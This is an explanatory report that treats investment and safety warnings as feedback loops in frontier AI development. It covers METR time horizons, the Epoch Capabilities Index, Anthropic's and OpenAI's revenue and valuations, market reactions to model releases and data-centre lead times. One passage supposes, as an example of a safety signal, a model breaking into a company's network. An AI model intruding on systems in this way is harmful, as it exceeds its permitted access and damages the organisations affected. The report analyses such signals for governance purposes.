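# Investment and safety warnings as feedback loops in frontier AI development

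## Feedback loops and delays, and the two loops in AI development

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Training such a model takes an enormous amount of computing power, and much of the money for it comes from investors who expect the next model to earn more than the last. These models have also done harm, or shown in tests that they could, and people inside and outside the companies have publicly warned about them. Growing capability therefore leads to both investment and warnings, and both can affect how fast capability grows. Engineers and economists call such arrangements feedback loops.

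### A shower with a long pipe

Suppose a shower is so far from the boiler that turning the tap takes 20 seconds to change the temperature at the shower head. The bather wants 38 degrees, feels 34, and turns the tap enough to add four degrees. Feeling no change, they make the same turn again at 5, 10 and 15 seconds. The first turn brings the water to 38 degrees at 20 seconds, but the other three take effect over the next 15 seconds and raise it to 50.

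The position of the tap is a *stock*, a quantity that accumulates, because it is the result of all the earlier turns. The speed at which the bather turns the tap is a *flow*, the rate at which a stock changes. The twenty seconds are a *delay*, the time between a cause and its effect. The chain from water temperature to hand to tap and back is a *balancing loop*, a closed chain of causes in which a rise in one quantity leads to a push that lowers it again (hot water makes the bather turn the tap down). This loop works well when the pipe is short, but the same bather following the same sensible rule gets scalded when the pipe is long.

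Now suppose a second person gets into another shower on the same boiler, which cannot supply enough hot water for both. When one person turns up the hot water, the other person's shower gets colder. The second person then turns up their own hot water, which makes the first shower colder, so the first person turns theirs up again. This is a *reinforcing loop*, a closed chain of causes in which a rise in one quantity leads to a further rise in that same quantity.

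How far a reinforcing loop runs depends on its *loop gain*, the proportional change that returns to a quantity after one trip round the loop, divided by the change that started it. If one bather draws 10 per cent more hot water and the neighbour's reaction pushes them to draw another 5 per cent, the gain is 0.5, and the increases of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 20 per cent. If the first 10 per cent led to another 12 instead, the gain would be 1.2, each increase would be bigger than the one before, and only the size of the boiler would limit the growth. In a balancing loop the returning change has the opposite sign, so the gain is negative.

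### The capital loop

The reinforcing loop in AI development, the capital loop, runs like this:

investment → chips and data centres → training run → capability → revenue and expectations → investment

Investors give money to a frontier developer, which spends much of it on computing power. The developer usually rents this from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which build the data centres and buy the chips from chip makers, mainly Nvidia. The developer then trains a model. If the training run goes well, the model can do more, customers pay for it, investors raise their estimate of what the next model will be worth, and the developer goes back to them for a larger sum. This loop builds up two stocks, installed chips and capability, and neither disappears when investment stops.

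Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, describes much the same chain, in which finance enables infrastructure, infrastructure conditions capability, and expected productivity feeds back into finance. Herrera does not test this conceptual framework on data, but does identify a weak link in the chain, since capability makes productivity possible without guaranteeing it.

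The loop can bring in new investment before that productivity arrives, because expectations change faster than revenue. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying a single chart of AI progress for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in the hope that the chart's curve keeps climbing. The article is good evidence that investors watch the chart, but it doesn't measure how much the chart has affected investment.

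### The safety loop, and where it forks

A safety signal is an incident, test result, resignation or expert warning which shows that a system is or may be harmful. The safety loop is the balancing loop in which such signals lead to decisions that slow or restrict training:

capability → incident → detection → disclosure → decision → slower training → less growth in capability

The safety warning loop begins when a more capable system does something harmful, either in use or in a test. The developer's monitoring staff, an outside evaluator or the victim has to notice. Someone, usually the developer or the evaluator but sometimes a journalist or a departing employee, then has to tell others. The developer's management can respond by postponing a training run, or a government can order it to. Cloud companies could in principle withhold chips, and investors could withhold money. The loop closes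 only if less training takes place than would have otherwise.

When news comes out that a model has broken into a company's network, regulators learn that the model is dangerous, and investors learn that it is very good at a difficult job. *Rerouting* happens between disclosure and decision, when such a signal leads to more investment in AI instead of slower training. The signal then leaves the safety loop and enters the capital loop at the expectations step. Governments can also reroute a signal by concluding that their country needs such systems before a rival has them.

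The chart that investors use to decide whether to invest in AI was made for people worried about AI. It comes from METR, a small nonprofit in Berkeley. The Indian Express reports that METR split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 to provide credible outside evaluations, so that the public and policymakers could follow the pace of progress. Philanthropies supply most of its funding, and it accepts free computing credits but no money from the major AI companies.

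A signal can also change what a developer does without changing how much it trains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports that documented working weeks on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September, growing markedly faster after the company responded to an incident at the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July. This is a real response to a warning, but it belongs in the safety loop only if training also slowed, which staff time does not measure.

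### Two yardsticks of pace

Judging whether a response is fast or slow requires knowing how fast capability is advancing. METR's chart shows models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and, for most of them, uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs a model six times on each task, fits a curve of success probability against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

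A twelve-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works alone. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it can do. The human times come from people new to the job, so METR suggests thinking of what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time, rather than what someone who knows the project could do.

Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's time-horizon estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence for an upper bound. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude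 Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By November 2026 the usual figure was four months, as in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, estimated how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people differ from one another. The doubling time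 could also be wrong if METR's stronger professionals did the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the early growth on the chart took little improvement in ability.

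The choice of tasks also matters. METR's original tasks have clear answers that a program can check. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

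*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay of the same month, goes further and argues that task horizons in real work are far shorter than the chart implies and grow more slowly. It relies on internal data from OpenAI and Google. In OpenAI's figures, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, well below what the chart suggests. These figures strongly support the claim that horizons are shorter, but they give less support to the claim that they grow more slowly. Agents completed 23 per cent of those tasks in March, and by October they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long, so the horizon at that modest standard of reliability at least doubled in seven months. The essay's claim of slow growth concerns 80 per cent reliability, a much harder standard.

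The other measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), initially nearly 40, into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other scores are relative to those two. According to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the latest leaders are GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

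Frontier scores on the ECI climb in a straight line. They have no doubling time because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 300 would not mean twice the ability of 150. Epoch AI measures a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. A straight line on the ECI is compatible with exponential growth on METR's chart, just as exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

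ECI scores also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equivalent to more than five months of progress. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, has since changed the statistical method to make such intervals more reliable. A single score also doesn't show differences by field, such as Astra's lead in mathematics and Fable 5.1's lead in software engineering.

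### Why a delay counts in doublings

The effect of a delay depends on how much changes during it. If shower water took twenty seconds to respond to the tap, the delay would do no harm to a bather who adjusted the tap once a minute, because each adjustment would take effect before the next. If AI capability doubles every *T* months and a response takes *D* months to begin, capability grows by a factor of 2 to the power *D/T* before the response begins.

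| Doubling time | 1-month delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold during a year's delay, before the response begins. If the trend held, a regulator who spent a year working on the problems of a model with a 12-hour horizon would finish when models had 96-hour horizons. Over the same year, scores on the ECI would rise 14 points, the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Delays in detection, disclosure and decision add up, so a government that decides quickly gains little if the developer took nine months to notice the problem.

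Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, conclude from this kind of arithmetic that the case for strong intervention may weaken as evidence comes in, because the measure may no longer work by the time regulators understand the harm. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good when officials know the least. The comparison supports being able to act early, but it doesn't show which early signals deserve action, and reacting to all of them causes problems too.

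The bottom row of the table allows for the possibility that the doubling time is itself shrinking. AI models now help to build their successors. This forms a shorter reinforcing loop inside the capital loop, and it can run without a new round of funding. METR spent eleven weeks examining this at Anthropic. It found that the company's in-house version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that each round leaves less time to check a model's safety before it starts helping to build the next. If horizons sped up in the same proportion, the doubling time would fall from four months to about two, although the four-month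 figure may already include some of the acceleration. Outsiders have limited means of checking any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### The question

A safety signal could lower the rate of training, raise it or leave it unchanged, and any effect could come after a delay. The rate of training here means the total computing power that frontier developers put into training new models per month. The total is used because a pause at one company may only send its customers and investors to another. The effect of a signal has to be measured against the training that would have happened without it. The industry is growing so fast that developers will nearly always train more in the month after a warning than in the month before it, whether the warning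 did nothing, slowed them a little or helped them raise the money.

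## How capability gains bring in money

In the capital loop, a more capable model brings in money through two channels. Customers pay to use the model today (the *revenue channel*), and investors pay in advance for a share of what later models may earn (the *expectations channel*). The delay between a capability gain and the money it brings in differs between the two channels, and a safety signal could stop the money from one but not the other.

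### Customers pay for use

Anthropic bills most of its customers by the token, the unit of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. In its prospectus, the company said it expected these usage fees to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Existing customers can therefore move their work to a new model on the day of its release, and their next bill will reflect the change. New customers have to sign a contract first, though they can shorten that step by buying through a cloud company they already use. About half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud partners, according to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

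Most of the growth probably came from existing customers using Claude more. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Over the same year, the number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900.

Anthropic's growth in the second half of 2026 is a rough test of how quickly revenue responds to the quality of a company's models relative to its rivals'. Its revenue grew by 132 per cent in the first quarter, 144 per cent in the second and only 47 per cent in the third, according to CNBC figures in Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes the slowdown to a weak period for Anthropic's models, when users disliked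 several of them and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *run rate* (the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year, often one month times twelve) rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $71 billion at the end of September, or about 4.5 per cent a month. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 late in September, and in October its run rate rose 14 per cent, to $81 billion.

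If the new model caused that jump, the delay from release to revenue is about a month. Other causes are possible, and thezvi mentions claims that demand dips in summer. OpenAI's growth is also hard to attribute to a new model. The company told investors that growth had sped up after the launch of Astra, according to Reuters' sources, cited by The Paypers (2026). Its run rate rose 77 per cent in the third quarter, according to Parkiet's *Przychód OpenAI o niemal 20 mld dolarów mniejszy, niż oczekiwano* (2026), which implies about $28 billion at the end of June and $50 billion at the end of September. But Bloomberg had already reported more than $40 billion in August, and Astra only came out on 3 September. Unless the August figure used a different method, more than half of the quarter's growth came before Astra's release.

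Anthropic's revenue has come to cover nearly all of its operating expenses, including the cost of developing its next model. The prospectus figures imply that revenue covered 11 per cent of these expenses in 2024, 36 per cent in 2025 and 96 per cent in the first half of 2026. The largest expense is computing power, which Anthropic uses both to train models and to serve customers. The company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. It lost $567 million in the third, mainly because it bought $5 billion of computing power at short notice, which cost much more than multiyear contracts would have, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). OpenAI remained more dependent on investors, and its losses were still growing in the quarter when Anthropic made a profit, according to Mint's *The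 biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*.

### Two companies in figures

Before the prospectus, most figures for these companies came from their own announcements or from people who talked to journalists. InterCapital (2026), an investment firm, traces Anthropic's run rate from about $87 million in January 2024 to $47 billion in May 2026. Inc. Russia (2025) relays Reuters' 2025 figures for both companies. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI forecasts revenue to surpass US$280bil by 2030* (2026) cites OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, for the company's run rates at the end of 2024 and 2025. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) includes the announcements of Anthropic's last three private rounds, and tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu?* gives the company's valuation after Microsoft and Nvidia invested in November 2025.

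| Period | Anthropic run rate | Anthropic valuation | OpenAI run rate | OpenAI valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 to March 2025 | $1bn | $61.5bn | $6bn | |
| August to October 2025 | over $5bn, then near $7bn | $183bn | $13bn | $500bn |
| November and December 2025 | $9bn | about $350bn | $20bn | |
| February to May 2026 | $30bn, then $47bn | $380bn, then $965bn | | $852bn |
| July to September 2026 | $65bn, then $71bn | | over $40bn, then about $50bn or nearly $70bn | |
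| October and November 2026 | $81bn | about $1.5tn | | $1.25tn to $1.4tn (sought) |

A fast-growing company's booked revenue for a year is lower than its year-end run rate, because it earned less in the earlier months. OpenAI reportedly booked $13 billion in 2025 and ended the year at an annual run rate of $20 billion. Anthropic booked $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter.

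Media first reported that OpenAI had indicated to investors a run rate of close to $70 billion for September 2026, but in October OpenAI gave investors a figure of almost $50 billion. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the higher figure came mainly from trying to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, which counts sales through cloud partners that OpenAI leaves out. CNBC's source, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), said that the earlier figure, which CNBC put at $68 billion, counted gross revenue from partnerships with companies like Nvidia. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) attributes the higher figure to investors, who took $40 billion for August and added the 70 per cent growth that OpenAI later told them about. The Paypers, however, gives $70 billion as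 OpenAI's projection for the end of 2026.

The lower figure, $50 billion, fits OpenAI's accounts better. OpenAI booked $6.7 billion in the second quarter, or about $27 billion a year, and growth of 77 per cent takes that to $47 billion. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how much OpenAI has available to spend. The higher figure may be fairer for ranking OpenAI against Anthropic, but nobody outside the companies can check that until OpenAI publishes a prospectus of its own.

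### Ten times the revenue per 15 points

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found that the leading developer's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI measures gains of 14 points a year, which implies tenfold revenue growth about every 13 months.

The forecasters fitted a curve to two quantities that both rose steadily over the same few years, so the result is a correlation. Anything else that grew steadily in those years would fit about as well. They name two candidates: the share of computing power that developers use to serve customers instead of training, and the profit margin on that service. Revenue also pays for the chips that train the next model, so causation runs in both directions. The forecasters expect a slowdown, so instead of extrapolating the fitted slope, they currently estimate growth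 of five to seven times a year.

The slope also depends on whose revenue you count. Between the end of 2024 and the autumn of 2026, the top score on the index rose by 23 points, from o1 to GPT-6 Astra, which by the rule should have multiplied revenue by about 35. Anthropic's run rate multiplied by 81 and OpenAI's by about 8. The leader's revenue (OpenAI's $6 billion at the start, Anthropic's $81 billion at the end) multiplied by 13 or 14. A developer's revenue seems to depend a great deal on which customers it wins from its rivals, and the frontier score doesn't measure that.

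### Investors pay in advance

In the expectations channel, investors try a new model or read about its results, estimate what the company might earn from later models, and agree on a price for new shares. For a private company, the delay is mostly the wait for the next share sale, because the share price changes only when someone sells shares. Anthropic's valuations since March 2025 were two and a half to six months apart, so it could take half a year for a model released just after one funding round to affect the valuation in the next.

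Investors look at revenue as well as models. Hürriyet Daily News describes the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as the clearest signal of demand that investors have, and shares of Nvidia, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave traded lower after the news of OpenAI's smaller figure. The two channels are therefore linked, because customers' payments provide cash and also give investors evidence about the future.

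Revenue growth has raised Anthropic's valuation more than any growth in investors' enthusiasm. Investors valued the company at about 37 times its run rate in September 2025, 21 times in May 2026, and 18 or 19 times at its listing in November. Over that period its valuation rose eightfold while its run rate rose sixteenfold. Investors had also underestimated Anthropic's revenue growth. In October 2025 the company's optimistic target for its 2026 run rate was $26 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion* (2025), and a year later the actual figure was three times that.

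Even so, these prices depend on a great deal of growth. PitchBook (2026), a provider of data on private companies, calculated that a valuation of $965 billion requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, seven to ten times the run rate at the time, with 40 to 50 per cent of it left after the direct costs of the service. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at only $150 billion in October 2026, when the company was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion in meetings with investors. Because these two figures differ by a factor of about thirteen, expectations could shift a lot without any change in revenue.

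Some investors may buy AI shares without expecting any particular company to do well. *Hedging the Singularity*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes AI shares as partial insurance, because people who might lose their income to AI can buy a stake in whatever replaces them. In its model, a 1 per cent probability of such a disruption is enough to roughly double the price of AI shares relative to their dividends, compared with other shares. This motive could therefore have a large effect on prices, but the model doesn't measure how many investors have it.

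The money that investors pay in advance can also go unspent for a while. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Very little of the money raised had yet gone into chips or training. Anthropic will need it for its purchase commitments, contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years, which came to about $895 billion by the autumn. When Anthropic (2026) announced the $65 billion round in May, it said the money would go to safety and interpretability research, more computing power, and products and partnerships.

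Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, the first standalone frontier developer to do so. It priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market debut on record, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). A private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors outside the exchange, brought another $26 billion, for a total of $107.3 billion. Some of this went to Anthropic's seven founders, who sold more than 23 million of the shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $2 billion at the offer price. The shares closed their first day 17 per cent above the offer price. That gain went to the buyers, but it will let Anthropic ask for a higher price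 the next time it sells shares.

The buyers in the placement included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic computing power and resell its models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and Nvidia makes many of the chips. Some of what they invest will come back to them as orders, which gives them a reason to invest that ordinary shareholders lack. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which put about $1.5 billion into Anthropic before the listing, expects most of the value to go to "whoever is at the frontier", which is an ordinary shareholder's reason to invest.

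### One company's release, another company's spending

If investors and customers pay for frontier capability, a rival's new model threatens both sources of money. Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on many measures. At the start of December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a temporary "code red" and told staff to pause other projects and improve ChatGPT. Work on advertising, which would have brought in revenue, reportedly stopped. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026* describes GPT-5.2 as OpenAI's response, but not a decisive one.

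GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI almost certainly had the model well under way by then, so its immediate response was to move people around and perhaps bring a release forward. Spending takes longer to change and is harder to attribute to a rival. That winter OpenAI reportedly sought up to $100 billion at a valuation of about $830 billion, and in February 2026 it was close to finishing the first part of a round of more than $100 billion. It would have needed a lot of money even without Gemini 3, since its computing capacity had already grown from 200 megawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. The Hindustan Times article connects OpenAI's rising training costs to competition, but it can't show how much of those costs OpenAI would have had anyway.

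Competition for customers affects the industry's total training more than it affects any one company. When a customer leaves OpenAI for Google, the industry's revenue stays the same, but OpenAI now has a reason to train a better model and Google has more money to do so. Each company's better model then puts pressure on the other to respond. A company that falls behind can keep competing only while investors believe it will catch up, because its revenue is shrinking just as it needs to spend more.

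In the same way, one company's fundraising can prompt a rival to raise money. Two sources told Reuters that OpenAI was moving quickly in October 2026 to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic's listing.

### How shares and bonds move when a model comes out

The prices of listed shares change within seconds, so economists can use them to see how expectations change around a release. Most have had to study other companies' shares because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models, to build a weekly measure of growth in AI use from January 2024 to April 2026. They then ranked companies by how closely their share prices moved with it.

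In the five days around a release by a frontier developer, shares in the companies most exposed to AI use outperformed those in the least exposed by 1.7 per cent. After adjustment for other known influences on share prices, such as company size, the gap was 0.9 per cent and only weakly significant. Other developers' releases had smaller effects. Much of the extra return on exposed shares came in weeks without a release. The gap was 0.60 per cent a week in the full sample and 0.34 per cent with release weeks removed. Investors seem to learn about AI from its use as well as from launches, though OpenRouter's customers include many developers and account for only about 2 per cent of global use.

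Studies of single companies' announcements give mixed results. Terada's *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* found that ChatGPT's release had no significant effect on the shares of Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Chou, Chen and He's *OpenAI's technological announcements* found that Taiwanese shares associated with AI did better than those of matched firms after OpenAI's announcements, and that the gap widened over longer periods. Taiwan makes much of the AI hardware, which may be why its shares reacted and those of the American companies did not.

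A good model can also push share prices down. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Nvidia's shares fell 17.0 per cent between 24 and 27 January, once investors had seen adoption figures and outside analyses. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), part of the fall came from DeepSeek's claim that training had been unusually cheap, which suggested that developers might need fewer chips. After the release of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, Nvidia's shares fell 4.6 per cent almost at once. These are raw price changes, and other news arrived in both periods (a war flared up again in the second), so neither figure measures the effect of a model alone. Falls still make sense, because capability attracts investment only if investors think the companies whose shares they can buy will profit from it.

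*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that US government bond yields, the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, fell around the release of new AI models. It examined yields around each of 30 release dates of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed down for about six weeks. This is surprising because investors who expected AI to make everyone much richer, or to kill everyone, would have less reason to save, which should raise interest rates.

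To see whether chance could explain this, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates. After correction for the number of bonds tested, the fall was significant within 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039), but not within 30 (p = 0.132). They also shifted the whole series of bond yields against the real dates, because random dates are a poor comparison if companies hurry out a model when a rival releases one. The 15-day result was weaker in this test (p = 0.080).

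Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with 47 models, 23 of them with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, for a total effect near zero. The findings also differ on what investors were reacting to. Andrews and Farboodi found that the fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier. Björkegren found that the response depended on whether the model was open, with no meaningful difference by forecasts or model quality. This makes it harder to argue that bond investors are responding to capability itself.

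Explanations for the falling yields range from pessimistic to optimistic. In the simplest model Andrews and Farboodi use, yields fall because investors expect consumption to grow more slowly or think either extreme outcome is less likely. But AI might instead enrich people who save a lot, which would raise demand for safe bonds. thetwocents, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argues that growth from AI would make government debt safer, and that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully priced it in. Lower yields would make it cheaper to borrow for data centres, but a fall of 0.1 points helps Anthropic little, since according to thezvi its junior debt trades at around 8.5 per cent.

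## From money to training runs: chips, data centres and long contracts

A dollar that Anthropic raised at its stock market listing in November 2026 might help train a model released in May 2027, or one released in March 2029. The date depends mostly on whether the data centre the dollar pays for already exists.

### One dollar on its way to a model

The developer first signs a contract for computing capacity. Anthropic has bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company pays as the capacity becomes available, so investors' money can stay in the bank for a year or more while the supplier builds. This is one reason Anthropic still had most of what investors had given it in June. The supplier often builds with borrowed money, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes chip suppliers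 helping to guarantee such loans.

Companies then order the chips, put up the building and connect the power at the same time. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, banks agreed in October 2026 to finance $63 billion of chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, and Anthropic expects the first deliveries in 2027. The building usually takes longer. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) says that building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years. There is no typical time for connecting the power. Anthropic warns investors that permits, lawsuits and shortages of parts can all delay it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*.

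Renting a finished data centre avoids nearly all of this. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has an AI subsidiary that trains the Grok models. According to its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX signed contracts with Anthropic in May 2026 for capacity in its Colossus data centres, and Anthropic's use increased over May and June.

A training run can take weeks or months and may fail, as Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Testing before release has no standard length.

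| Step | Typical duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Contract to first use | 12 to 18 months, including construction | Tom's Hardware |
| Chip order | From about two months | UA.News: financed in October 2026, deliveries from 2027 |
| Building | 1 to 2 years | Ma |
| Power connection | No fixed length | UA.News on causes of delay |
| Ramp-up in an existing data centre | Up to 2 months | SpaceX's prospectus, in Willison |
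| Training run | Weeks or months | Financial Express |
| Testing and release | No standard length | One month assumed below |

Only the slowest of the parallel steps affects the total:

total = max(chips, building, power) + training + testing

Chips that arrive before the power supply is ready sit unused until it is. If training takes three months and testing takes one, a model trained in a new data centre is finished 16 to 28 months after the contract, compared with about six months in a rented one.

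Once the capacity opens, AI developers use only part of it to train models. Tom's Hardware estimates that of each dollar Anthropic spent on computing power in the first half of 2026, at most 27 cents went on serving paying customers and at least 66 cents on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

The building time also delays any effect a safety signal has through investors. If a warning had scared investors away in November 2026, developers with enough cash would still have received the data centres they had already ordered, and the funding cut would have affected training a year or two later. At a doubling time of four months, time horizons would have doubled three to six times by then.

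### Ordering for demand a year or two away

A developer has to order capacity long before it knows how much its customers will use. Suppose it expects demand to grow *g*-fold a year and orders capacity to match, which takes *D* years to arrive. If demand grows *a*-fold a year instead, the developer ends up with (*g*/*a*) to the power *D* times the capacity it needs. A developer that expects tenfold growth, gets fivefold growth and waits two years has four times the capacity it needs. With a two-month wait, it would have only 12 per cent more than it needs.

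Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar example in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was heading for around $10 billion, so two more such years would take it to $1 trillion. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing power a year expecting that revenue and earned only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. If the growth came a year late, Anthropic would have only $100 billion of revenue to pay the same bill. Amodei said he would rather risk having too little capacity to meet demand.

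By May, Anthropic had too little computing capacity. Amodei told the company's developer conference that it had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but that it had grown at an annualised rate of eightyfold in the first quarter. Infobae's *La IA crece más rápido de lo que su propio creador* (2026) links the shortage to the usage limits and waits Claude users had been experiencing.

Eightyfold annualised growth means that demand roughly tripled in one quarter, since tripling every quarter for a year gives 81-fold growth. This fits the run rate, which more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April, according to Deccan Herald's *Anthropic’s CEO says it could grow by 80 times this year*. The planned tenfold annual growth would have raised demand to about 1.8 times its starting level by the end of the quarter, so actual demand was about 1.7 times the plan. Infobae describes demand as eight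 times higher than planned, but that figure compares the two annual rates after only three months.

Growth then slowed. By October the run rate was nine times its level at the end of 2025, so a plan for tenfold growth over the calendar year would have been nearly right overall, although far off in the spring. It is unclear how firmly Anthropic held that plan, since even its optimistic target from October 2025 was far lower.

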